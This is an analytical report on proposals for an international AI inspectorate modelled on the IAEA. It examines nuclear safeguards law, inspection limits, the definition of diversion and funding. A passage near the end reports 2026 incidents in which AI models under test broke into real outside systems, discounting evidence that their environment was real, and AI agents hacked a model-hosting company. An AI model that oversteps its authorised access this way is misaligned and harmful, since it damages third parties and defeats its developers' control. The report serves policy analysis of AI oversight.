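# An IAEA for AI: the objections of nuclear safeguards and nonproliferation practitioners

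## The proposals, the agency they copy and the people who object

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international body that would inspect and restrain the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) projects, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, popularized the idea in May 2023, and UN officials, company leaders and academics have since proposed several versions. Specialists in nuclear safeguards and nonproliferation, the field that tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, have mostly responded that the IAEA model does not fit AI. Their objections are based on details of nuclear inspection that the proposals rarely explain.

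### The International Atomic Energy Agency

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Eighty-one nations approved its Statute in October 1956 and the agency came into being in July 1957, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Statute gives the agency two tasks: to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) to have nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to acquire them and accepts IAEA checks. In return, these states get help with civil nuclear technology, from radiotherapy to power plants, as CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* recounted in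 July 2023.

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for verifying that a state keeps its promise not to use nuclear material for weapons. They do not include preventing reactor accidents (nuclear safety) or theft (nuclear security). A state declares its nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the declaration with records, measurements and samples at power plants, research reactors and similar sites. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, point out that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, and that inspectors can detect these materials' signatures from even the tiniest traces.

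### Compute, chips, training runs and weights

An inspectorate for AI would also need something physical to inspect, and most proposals choose compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. It comes mainly from AI chips, specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. In a training run, thousands of these chips in a data centre adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well, which takes months for the most capable systems. The finished numbers, called model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download this file.

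Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Runs of that size need large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that only a handful of companies make. The other ingredients of a model, data and algorithms, are close to impossible to control, as CyberScoop noted, so would-be regulators focus on the chips.

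### The sample proposal

On 22 May 2023, three of OpenAI's co-founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), this report's test case. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the single paragraph about an agency, they expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts and listed what it should be able to do.

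| Element | What OpenAI proposed | What the paragraph leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute | The figure, and who sets and revises it |
| Inspection | The authority can inspect systems | Whether inspectors see chips, code, weights or only the running model |
| Audits | The authority can require audits | Which records, and which auditors |
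| Compliance tests | The authority tests systems against safety standards | Who writes the standards |
| Deployment | The authority can restrict the degree of deployment | Whether it can forbid a release outright, or recall a model |
| Security | The authority can set conditions on levels of security | Which thieves the developer must be able to keep out |
| Tracking | Someone tracks compute and energy use | Who reports, and to whom |
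| Purpose | Reducing existential risk, with questions such as what an AI may say left to individual countries | How to tell the two apart in a disputed case |
| Exemption | No licences or audits for companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold | What happens when a cheaper model later reaches that capability |

OpenAI envisaged two steps toward the agency. Companies would voluntarily adopt some of what it might one day require, and individual countries would then put those requirements into law. The founders did not say how national rules would become an international authority. Elsewhere in the post, they suggested that the agency could also back an agreement to limit how fast frontier AI capability may grow each year.

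The list is an odd mixture of the IAEA's work and a national nuclear regulator's. Testing against safety standards and restricting deployment are what a national regulator does when it licenses a reactor, whereas IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether any material has gone to weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Altman has also suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the operation of American nuclear plants. The paragraph contains no membership rules, benefits for those who join or penalties for those who cheat, all of which a treaty lawyer would look for.

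### Belfield's agency and chip treaty

Critics in 2023 had little more than this to criticize. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concedes that nobody had offered a substantive positive design by then. He dated his own design September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. It pairs an International AI Agency with a treaty on chips, modeled on how the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty support each other.

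Under the scheme, each government would legally require companies to give notice of any training run above a compute threshold, for which Belfield takes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard. Companies would also report on their security, disclose large data centres and share safety test results. Compute is a proxy for danger because developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. The agency would build on these national regimes by writing common standards, monitoring and inspecting compliance, and promoting research and access to the technology. Belfield copies the IAEA's double mandate almost word for word, replacing atomic energy with frontier AI (the largest and most capable models). The agency's inspectors would look at firms and facilities, whereas a rival design, the International AI Organisation, would mostly certify whole jurisdictions,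 as international aviation bodies do.

Belfield would build the agency in five phases. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would first evaluate a new generation of models and then share data and methods through their international network. Next, the intergovernmental AI summits that began in 2023 would turn common practice into standards. Officials would then begin monitoring companies by comparing what they publish with what they had promised, and by trying out cryptographic checks that show whether companies are complying without exposing the content of a computation. Finally, inspectors would visit data centres, concentrating on the largest clusters of chips, and might only examine randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

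Belfield finds the IAEA's slow start encouraging. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its standard inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty came some thirteen years after its founding. However, he uses "safeguards" to mean standards for safe and secure AI, and he describes IAEA safeguards as though they covered the safety of power plants, which they do not in the IAEA's own vocabulary. Anyone who borrows the term for a draft has to decide whether it means safety standards or safeguards in the IAEA's sense.

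The treaty, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, would put pressure on states to comply. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that came into compliance could buy them again. To enforce this, members would give each chip a unique identity in a registry, record every change of custody, audit suppliers at random and eventually require hardware features that reveal a chip's location or limit its use. Few governments would have to agree, because five economies (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) control the key points of the supply chain. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them would be a poor way to evade the ban.

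Belfield thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely. He cites the general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to existing US-led chip export controls and Western fear of espionage. The IAEA, by contrast, had both Cold War superpowers as members from its first year. Belfield also acknowledges that the whole scheme assumes frontier models will keep needing ever more compute. He accepts that the case for it would be far weaker if much more efficient algorithms arrived or developers learned to spread a training run over many sites.

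### Endorsements, 2023 to 2026

Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman named the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. By the end of June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also proposed a similar agency, and Belfield counts the Pope among that year's supporters. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) write in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as a guiding example in a 2025 interview.

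The statements of 2026 are looser, so citing them as support for an agency requires care. In August, Reuters' *Ecuadorean diplomat nominated as candidate to lead UN* (2026) reported that Tonga had nominated Ivonne A-Baki, a former Ecuadorian minister and ambassador, for UN secretary-general. In September she urged governments to regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the fuller version of the interview, published in Lithuanian as Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on the technology but did not mention the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, was a candidate for the same post, as Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) noted, and regards AI as neutral in itself.

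On 24 November 2026, Guterres asked the Security Council to work towards a multilateral framework for AI risk management with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year and suggested that countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Independent oversight could mean either inspectors with a right of entry or a panel that reads test reports.

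### The critics and what they know

The objections most relevant to this report come from people who work on safeguards and nonproliferation. Ian Stewart published his objections in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in June 2023, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a US research centre, posted the opening of his article on its website. A survey of the debate by CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, lists him among the nuclear experts. Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist by training, directed the international security programme at Chatham House in London and had earlier headed UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Her co-author Yasmin Afina is a researcher at UNIDIR.

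Much of this criticism consists of short commentaries. In a Chatham House piece labelled a four-minute read, Afina and Lewis argue in a few sentences that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI, because it is general-purpose software that spreads easily, whereas bomb-making depends on scarce, detectable materials. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, grants that the model looks reasonable at first sight, but argues from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and on what the threat is. The summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* adds his points that private companies dominate AI and that something intangible is difficult to safeguard.

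These experts give their conclusions but leave out most of the reasoning, so their arguments often have to be reconstructed from the way safeguards work. Testing the claim that AI is too intangible for safeguards, for example, requires knowing what nuclear inspectors measure, how precisely they measure it and what they do about undeclared material, and then asking which of those steps has a counterpart in a data centre. Part of what the practitioners wrote is also dated. Both commentaries described the evidence for catastrophic AI risk as thin, based on what was available in June 2023. Their points about inspection are much less dated. Afina and Lewis are open to an international body, but would prefer one closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments.

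Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn are defence scholars, and their article carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the US Department of Defense. They object that the nuclear analogy inflates expectations and distracts from practical governance sector by sector. This argument is about policy priorities and could be right even if AI inspection proved technically easy. An earlier Bulletin article, *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), describes both what the analogy captures and what it misses.

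AI policy researchers such as Akash Wasil and Miles Brundage bring knowledge of AI models and the companies that build them. OpenAI also thanks Brundage in the acknowledgements of the sample proposal. Judging whether inspectors could account for chips as they account for plutonium requires the knowledge of both AI researchers and safeguards specialists.

### The questions to put to a proposal

A safeguards specialist who had to assess OpenAI's paragraph, or any successor to it, could work through it in this order:

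1. What may the agency do, and in which states? OpenAI wrote of "any effort" above a threshold, but treaties bind governments.
2. What act would be a violation? Nuclear inspectors look for diversion, the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use, and an AI agency would need an equivalent.
3. Should the body that polices the technology also promote it?
4. What can inspectors count, and how much could go missing before they noticed?
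5. How would they look for what nobody has declared, such as a hidden data centre or a copied file of weights?
6. What follows when they find a violation, or when a government shuts them out?

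## Check the mandate: what the IAEA may do, and to which states

OpenAI's founders wanted an authority that could inspect "any effort" above a threshold. The IAEA has never had power that broad. Its inspectors work in a country under an agreement between the government and the agency, which sets what they may check, where, and for what purpose. Anyone copying the agency should therefore start with three texts: the IAEA Statute, Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the model agreement that puts Article III into practice.

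### The Statute

Article II of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to prevent military use only of its own assistance. The drafters of 1956 expected the agency to be a broker, and even a bank, for nuclear material. Members would make uranium and plutonium available, the agency would pass them on to approved projects, and the recipients would accept safeguards in return. Article III therefore allows safeguards on whatever the agency supplies or supervises. The agency may apply them to anything else only if the parties to an arrangement between states request it, or if a state requests it for its own nuclear activities. Article III also requires the agency to respect states' sovereign rights.

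Article XII gives the IAEA broad powers, which an advocate of a powerful AI agency could quote with some effect. The article's opening words confine these powers to the agency's own projects and to arrangements whose parties have asked for safeguards. Where safeguards do apply, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. The agency may also examine a reactor's design, require health and safety measures, approve the way a country chemically processes used fuel, and make the country deposit surplus plutonium to prevent stockpiling.

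The IAEA also lacks several powers that people often assume it has. It does not license reactors. Its safety standards bind only its own operations, operations that use its help, and those of anyone who asks for the standards to apply. It must protect nuclear material against theft and sabotage, but only material in its own possession. It must act in line with UN disarmament policies, but the Statute gives it no power to take weapons away from anyone.

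### The treaty and the model agreement

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its non-nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards agreements covering all nuclear material in peaceful use. A committee set up by the IAEA's Board of Governors (the member states that oversee its work) negotiated the standard terms, according to the VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament (2022). The IAEA published these terms in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. An agreement that follows this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

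Its "exclusive purpose" is to verify that a state does not divert nuclear material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Paragraph 28 sets the objective as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities (a significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb) and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The objective does not include prevention, because inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own plutonium. They can, however, make it likely that other governments will find out in time to act. Stewart's statement that safeguards give confidence that safeguarded facilities "cannot be used for weapons development" therefore goes further than the model agreement.

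Detection is valuable in nuclear safeguards because it gives governments time to respond. A government that has removed material from a civilian plant usually has to process it further and then build a weapon. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency's analysts estimate how long each route to weapons material would take a given state (up to two years, two to five years, or more) and assign more frequent and intensive checks to the shorter routes. A stolen file of model weights needs no such processing, and a thief with enough chips could run the model within hours. An AI agency that promised only detection would therefore give governments much less time than the IAEA does.

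The model agreement also restricts inspectors in ways that would surprise a reader who knew only Article XII:

- The state must consent to each inspector. It can reject a name and ask for another, although repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board.
- On routine inspections, inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" agreed in advance and see only the required records.
- They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. They may make some routine visits unannounced, chosen at random.
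- The agreement caps the routine effort. The allowance for a reactor is one sixth of a "man-year" of 300 days, or 50 inspector-days a year. The smallest sites get at most one routine inspection a year.
- Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. If they need the plant to do something, they ask.

If the agency finds a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, but it must first consult the state and agree with it on any extra access. In urgent cases, the Board can call on the state to act without delay. The Additional Protocol, a later supplement, widens access, though it too applies only to states that accept it. Inter Press Service reported that Trevor Findlay, who studied the agency for a Canadian think tank, called its powers "significantly hedged".

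Even agreed access depends on the state's cooperation and on conditions in the country. In June 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Board that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the declared Iranian sites attacked in June 2025 (IAEA 2026), even though Iran's safeguards agreement was still in force.

The IAEA's authority over military uses of nuclear material is also limited. Comprehensive agreements cover *peaceful* nuclear activities, and paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor. The state must tell the agency about the activity and promise not to make nuclear weapons with the material. The agency negotiates the timing and the reporting, but it doesn't approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. Australia is now consulting the IAEA about such an arrangement for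 its planned naval reactors, according to *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026).

A treaty that copied this language for AI would leave military data centres outside routine inspection. OpenAI's phrase "any effort" seems to include them, so a drafter would have to decide at the outset whether to cover them.

### Which states the inspectors cover

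The treaty divides states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, so the IAEA inspects the two groups very unequally. The numbers below come from the IAEA's report on 2024, when it applied safeguards in 190 states.

| States | Type of agreement | What inspectors may check | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty | Comprehensive | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | 182 |
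| United States, Russia, China, France, United Kingdom | Voluntary offer | Selected facilities among those the state offers; the state may withdraw material | 5 |
| India, Israel, Pakistan (outside the treaty) | Item-specific | Only the facilities, material and other items that the agreement covers | 3 |

At the end of 2024, three non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty still had no comprehensive agreement in force. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, have since brought theirs into force, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

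The agency's annual findings differ accordingly. For the states it knows most about, it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it can say only that material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". That finding does not cover their weapons programmes, because the treaty allows these states to make plutonium for bombs at other sites.

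This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the model to AI, because the main AI developers are in nuclear-weapon states. The leading ones are mostly American, their main competitors are Chinese, and Britain and France also have notable AI laboratories. Afina and Lewis describe the IAEA's inspections as checks on material in non-nuclear-weapon states. An AI agency that covered the same states would inspect Belgium and Brazil thoroughly, but in the United States and China it would inspect only the few data centres those governments volunteered. OpenAI's proposal makes sense only if the agency starts with the United States, including OpenAI itself.

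An AI treaty need not repeat the exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's negotiators were dealing with five countries that already had the bomb and would not give it up, whereas governments could write AI rules that apply equally to everyone. But the IAEA would then be no precedent for the most difficult task, inspecting great powers that already have the technology and intend to keep it. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer parallel, since each side accepted checks on forces that it kept. That parallel is not encouraging at present, because the last such agreement expired in February 2026 (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*).

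The voluntary offers still have some value as a precedent, because they show that nuclear-weapon states can admit international inspectors to civilian sites without opening their military ones. An AI agency could also start by inspecting data centres that governments volunteer, and use the visits to train staff and test equipment. It could not conclude from these visits that a country as a whole was complying.

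### States sign, companies operate

According to Digital Watch's summary, Stewart notes that private companies dominate AI. This suggests a second mismatch, because only states can join the IAEA and the agency makes its safeguards agreements with governments. But private firms also run nuclear plants, in Japan for example, and their governments have kept them under safeguards for decades.

Governments carry out their safeguards obligations through national law. A government that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement must set up a national system to account for and control nuclear material. Plant operators measure the material that arrives, leaves and remains, and keep their records for at least five years. The government reports each month's changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end. The IAEA must make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work,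 but it must also check the results with its own measurements.

Private ownership is therefore a weak objection to an AI agency. Belfield's design already has each government legally require its companies to report large training runs. A more serious problem is that the national authorities have to be competent and independent of those companies. When the IAEA decides how intensively to inspect a plant, one of its criteria is how far the operator is functionally independent of the state's accounting system. A ministry that relied on an AI company's engineers to tell it how much compute a training run had used would do badly on that criterion.

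The nuclear rules offer a usable answer to another apparent obstacle, companies' trade secrets. IAEA staff must protect any commercial secrets they learn, and the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can insist that inspectors study sensitive designs on its own premises instead of taking copies away. It can also ask the agency to draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without watching the step itself. An AI agency might draw such a boundary around a cluster of chips and record the electricity and data going in and out while the code stayed private. This legal device does not settle the technical question of whether those measurements would reveal enough.

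A comprehensive agreement covers peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. If an AI treaty used similar wording, the United States and the host country would both be responsible for a model that an American company trained in a rented data centre abroad. For shipments of nuclear material, the two states involved agree on the point at which responsibility passes from one to the other. An AI treaty would need an equivalent rule for training runs that a company from one country conducts in another.

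The agency also deals with industry before a plant exists. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, an IAEA evaluator describes "Safeguards by Design", guidance that encourages designers, equipment suppliers and buyers to plan for inspection from the start, because refitting a finished plant is expensive. Builders of large data centres are in a similar position, and an AI agency that became involved only after construction would probably have to rely on whatever meters and cameras the owner had installed.

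### What it costs, and who pays

The IAEA does its verification work on a modest budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, 39% of the €436.1 million operational regular budget. Nuclear safety and security together receive €42.8 million. Member states froze the total at its 2025 level with no allowance for inflation, which cut €51 million from the two-year draft.

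The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, according to Di Sario. Published counts of its inspectors differ. The headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350, while John Carlson and John Tilemann, two Australian safeguards and IAEA veterans, give "some 800" in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The two figures may cover different groups of staff, so neither is a safe basis for estimating how many people an AI agency would need.

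The figures for activity are firmer. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024 the IAEA worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, by its own count. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days at such sites in 2023. That is about eleven days per site. The 2026 verification budget comes to about €130,000 per site, including laboratories and headquarters.

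An AI agency that watched only the largest training runs would have far fewer sites to visit, so its cost need not be an obstacle. The source of its funding is more troubling. Carlson and Tilemann say the United States and China together account for 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late. According to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), the IAEA had enough money in June 2026 to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid their dues. Carlson and Tilemann say the two countries' delays amount to bullying and could give them undue influence over the IAEA's priorities. The only penalty for a member in debt is the loss of its vote once it owes two years' contributions.

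Donations cannot fully close the gap. WTTL, a trade newsletter, reported from a US government audit that the agency does not pay inspectors' salaries out of voluntary contributions, so the regular budget limits how many it can employ. The policy presumably keeps inspectors from depending on a donor's goodwill. An AI agency that shared its costs in the same way would depend for nearly half its income on the two governments whose companies it most needed to inspect. Drafters could reduce the risk by having governments collect a fee from developers for each large training run, or by requiring several years' dues in advance.

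### The sample proposal, power by power

The table below compares OpenAI's list with the IAEA's actual powers. Roman numerals refer to articles of the Statute and paragraph numbers to the model agreement.

| Power OpenAI wanted | Does the IAEA have it? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cover any effort above a threshold | In part: peaceful activities, in states with comprehensive agreements | Paras 1–2 |
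| Inspect systems | Yes, at agreed points and within limits | Paras 70–89 |
| Require audits | Yes, of nuclear material accounts | Paras 51–58, 72 |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Only where it gives help or a state asks | III, XII |
| Restrict deployment | No general power | None |
| Set levels of security | Only for material in its possession, as a general rule | IX |
| Track compute and energy use | Yes, for the nuclear counterpart: it keeps an inventory of each state's material | Paras 41, 59–69 |
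| Limit the yearly growth of capability | No | None |

The IAEA is therefore a reasonable precedent for inspection, audit and tracking, but a poor one for the other functions. Deployment shows the gap most clearly. When a state with a comprehensive agreement plans to export more than a small amount of nuclear material, it must notify the agency, normally at least two weeks before preparing the shipment. Inspectors may then identify, measure and put seals on the material, but they may not delay the shipment "in any way". An AI agency with the same power could examine a model before its release but could not delay the release.

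A limit on yearly growth would go against the model agreement's approach. The IAEA must avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development when it applies safeguards. A country may build as many civilian reactors as it can afford, provided it declares the material in them. The closest thing to a cap is the IAEA's old power to make a country deposit surplus plutonium, but that power falls under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, which covers projects the agency assists and arrangements where it has been asked to apply safeguards.

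Governments could still give a new agency stronger powers, but the IAEA's record supports a proposal only for the powers the agency has actually used. Proposals for other powers need a separate argument about why governments would agree to them. The Statute suggests one, since countries accepted intrusive conditions in exchange for nuclear assistance. Belfield's chip treaty offers access to advanced chips on similar terms. That bargain might attract countries that import their chips, but it offers little to the United States, which already has the leading developers and helps control the supply.

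OpenAI's exemption for small projects also has a nuclear precedent, which worked poorly. In 1974 the IAEA standardized a "small quantities protocol" to simplify safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material. The original text suspended the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify it there, so inspectors had no good way to check that a state still qualified. In 2005 the Board judged this a weakness and approved a stricter text, but the agency could not impose it on states that already had the old one. Fifteen states still had the original version in 2024, and the IAEA drew no conclusions about any of them. An AI treaty could excuse small developers from licences and audits, as OpenAI proposed, but it would still need a basic declaration from them and a right to check that they are small.

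## Define the violation: what would count as diversion in AI

OpenAI's paragraph lists what an authority could inspect, test and restrict, but it does not define a violation. Without a definition, inspectors can describe what they saw but cannot say whether anyone broke the rules. Nuclear inspectors can look for diversion because most governments agree that the spread of nuclear explosives is dangerous. The critics doubt that there is a comparable agreement about AI, or an act comparable to diversion.

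### Diversion in nuclear law

Lawyers took a long time to settle the legal meaning of diversion, which is wider than the usual shorthand of removing declared nuclear material from peaceful use. The IAEA's Statute does not contain the word, and Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, was surprised that neither "diversion" nor "non-compliance" had an accepted definition yet. He objected that the shorthand would let a state escape simply by never declaring its material. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary uses the wider sense, which covers any material that a state must place under safeguards, declared or not, if the state takes it from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or "for purposes unknown".

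Two phrases in this definition mean inspectors don't have to argue about a government's motives. The first is "other nuclear explosives". Kaushik and Korda's 2023 Vox article, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, mentions short-lived attempts during the Cold War to use nuclear explosions for construction. The treaty forbids the device itself, so a government cannot justify one by saying it is for digging canals.

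The second phrase, "purposes unknown", lowers the standard of proof. Carlson explains that inspectors will probably find only signs of possible weapons-related activity, not a finished weapon. The IAEA's Board can treat such signs as diversion if the evidence makes diversion more likely than not. Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement, the Board may also act when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A government that shuts inspectors out can therefore be in breach even if nobody proves where the material went.

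Inspectors can also watch for two physical markers. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%. Under American law (U.S. Code, *Title 22, §6324*), uranium is "highly enriched" at 20% or more, and Afina and Lewis put weapons material above 90%. The other marker is reprocessing, in which a plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium.

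The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment and allows reprocessing, so Klyman and Piliero overstate the case when they treat reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade as hard lines with no peaceful purpose beyond them. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran enriched uranium to 60% at plants that IAEA inspectors were visiting, which alarmed other governments but did not in itself breach its safeguards agreement. The IAEA has had procedures for inspecting reprocessing plants since the 1960s. The United States sets a firmer limit in its own agreements with nearly 50 countries, which, by Klyman and Piliero's account, receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich.

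A lawful plant usually becomes evidence of a violation when a state fails to declare it. Carlson expects the Board to conclude that diversion is the most likely explanation for a hidden enrichment or reprocessing plant. The Board has been more lenient about smaller omissions. In the cases of South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008, both countries had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. Both had weak national regulators, with problems such as poor training and a lack of independence, so an innocent explanation was plausible.

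An AI treaty could copy the duty to declare without much difficulty, but it would be harder to get states to agree on the danger that justifies that duty.

### Must governments agree on the danger first?

Afina and Lewis give the history behind Stewart's lesson that states act together only once they find a threat credible and agree on what it is. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed everyone what the weapon did, and fear of nuclear war was a main motive for both the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even then, governments took twelve years to set up the agency and about fifteen more to publish the model agreement. In *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (Foreign Policy, 2023), the analysts Drexel and Depp cited this record in calling an AI institution built fast enough to keep up with the technology "likely a pipe dream".

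Stewart's lesson combines two requirements, and it helps to take them separately, because events since 2023 have affected them differently.

On credibility, Stewart said in June 2023 that nobody had yet established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world, and Afina and Lewis found "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk. Those statements are now best read as views from before the four incidents that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed between July and September 2026. In each, its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and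 had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from a group that campaigns for strict controls, describes a similar episode. AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test, and on 21 September 2026 a UN-backed scientific panel responded that current safeguards were "unravelling". These incidents show that a capable model can cause unauthorised harm outside the laboratory while its developer believes it is contained, which was mostly conjecture in 2023. None of them was a catastrophe, and they do not show that one will happen.

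The second requirement, agreement on what the danger is, has advanced less. The 2026 incidents were failures of control by companies, and they resemble reactor accidents more than the diversion of plutonium. A government that worries about such incidents wants safer testing. One that worries about a rival's military AI wants to know what the rival is training. One that worries about terrorists wants developers to secure their model weights and screen their users. All three could sign a statement that advanced AI is dangerous and still disagree about what inspectors should look for.

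### How far governments agreed in 2026

In the UN debate of September 2026, only 22 countries, about one UN member in nine, joined even a general declaration that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre. Finland and Norway led the declaration. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026, Reuters) reports that Guterres asked the countries leading in AI the next day to share information on emerging safety risks and cooperate on testing. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

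President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That month, the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*. China's president, Xi Jinping, did not attend the assembly, but in November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

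An essay in a party journal does not commit China to anything, and a president's position can change. For now, though, the consensus objection applies most strongly to the government with jurisdiction over the leading developers. That government does not accept that the danger calls for an international body, so a treaty based on shared alarm would begin without its most important member.

Belfield replies that the early stages of his plan can produce consensus. In 2024 he saw "a remarkable degree of agreement" among the key states that frontier AI could pose serious national security challenges, although he conceded that scientists had no consensus on the risks. His plan begins with model tests, which, together with regular scientific reports, would replace speculation about the danger with measurements, for example of how much a model helps someone plan a biological or cyber attack.

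Belfield's stages also address how to define a violation. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments said they would identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own thresholds and say what they would do on reaching each one. If states adopted such thresholds as common standards, they would define the danger one ability at a time, without first settling whether AI might destroy the world.

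The staged approach is a reasonable answer to Stewart, whose lesson does not rule out building agreement gradually. But it assumes that governments keep moving in the same direction. In January 2025, Trump revoked one of Belfield's examples of emerging rules, a US executive order that tied extra scrutiny to training compute. The incidents of 2026 were stronger evidence than most test results, and they did not persuade him. The staged approach can give undecided governments facts, but it has no step for a government that sees the facts and still refuses.

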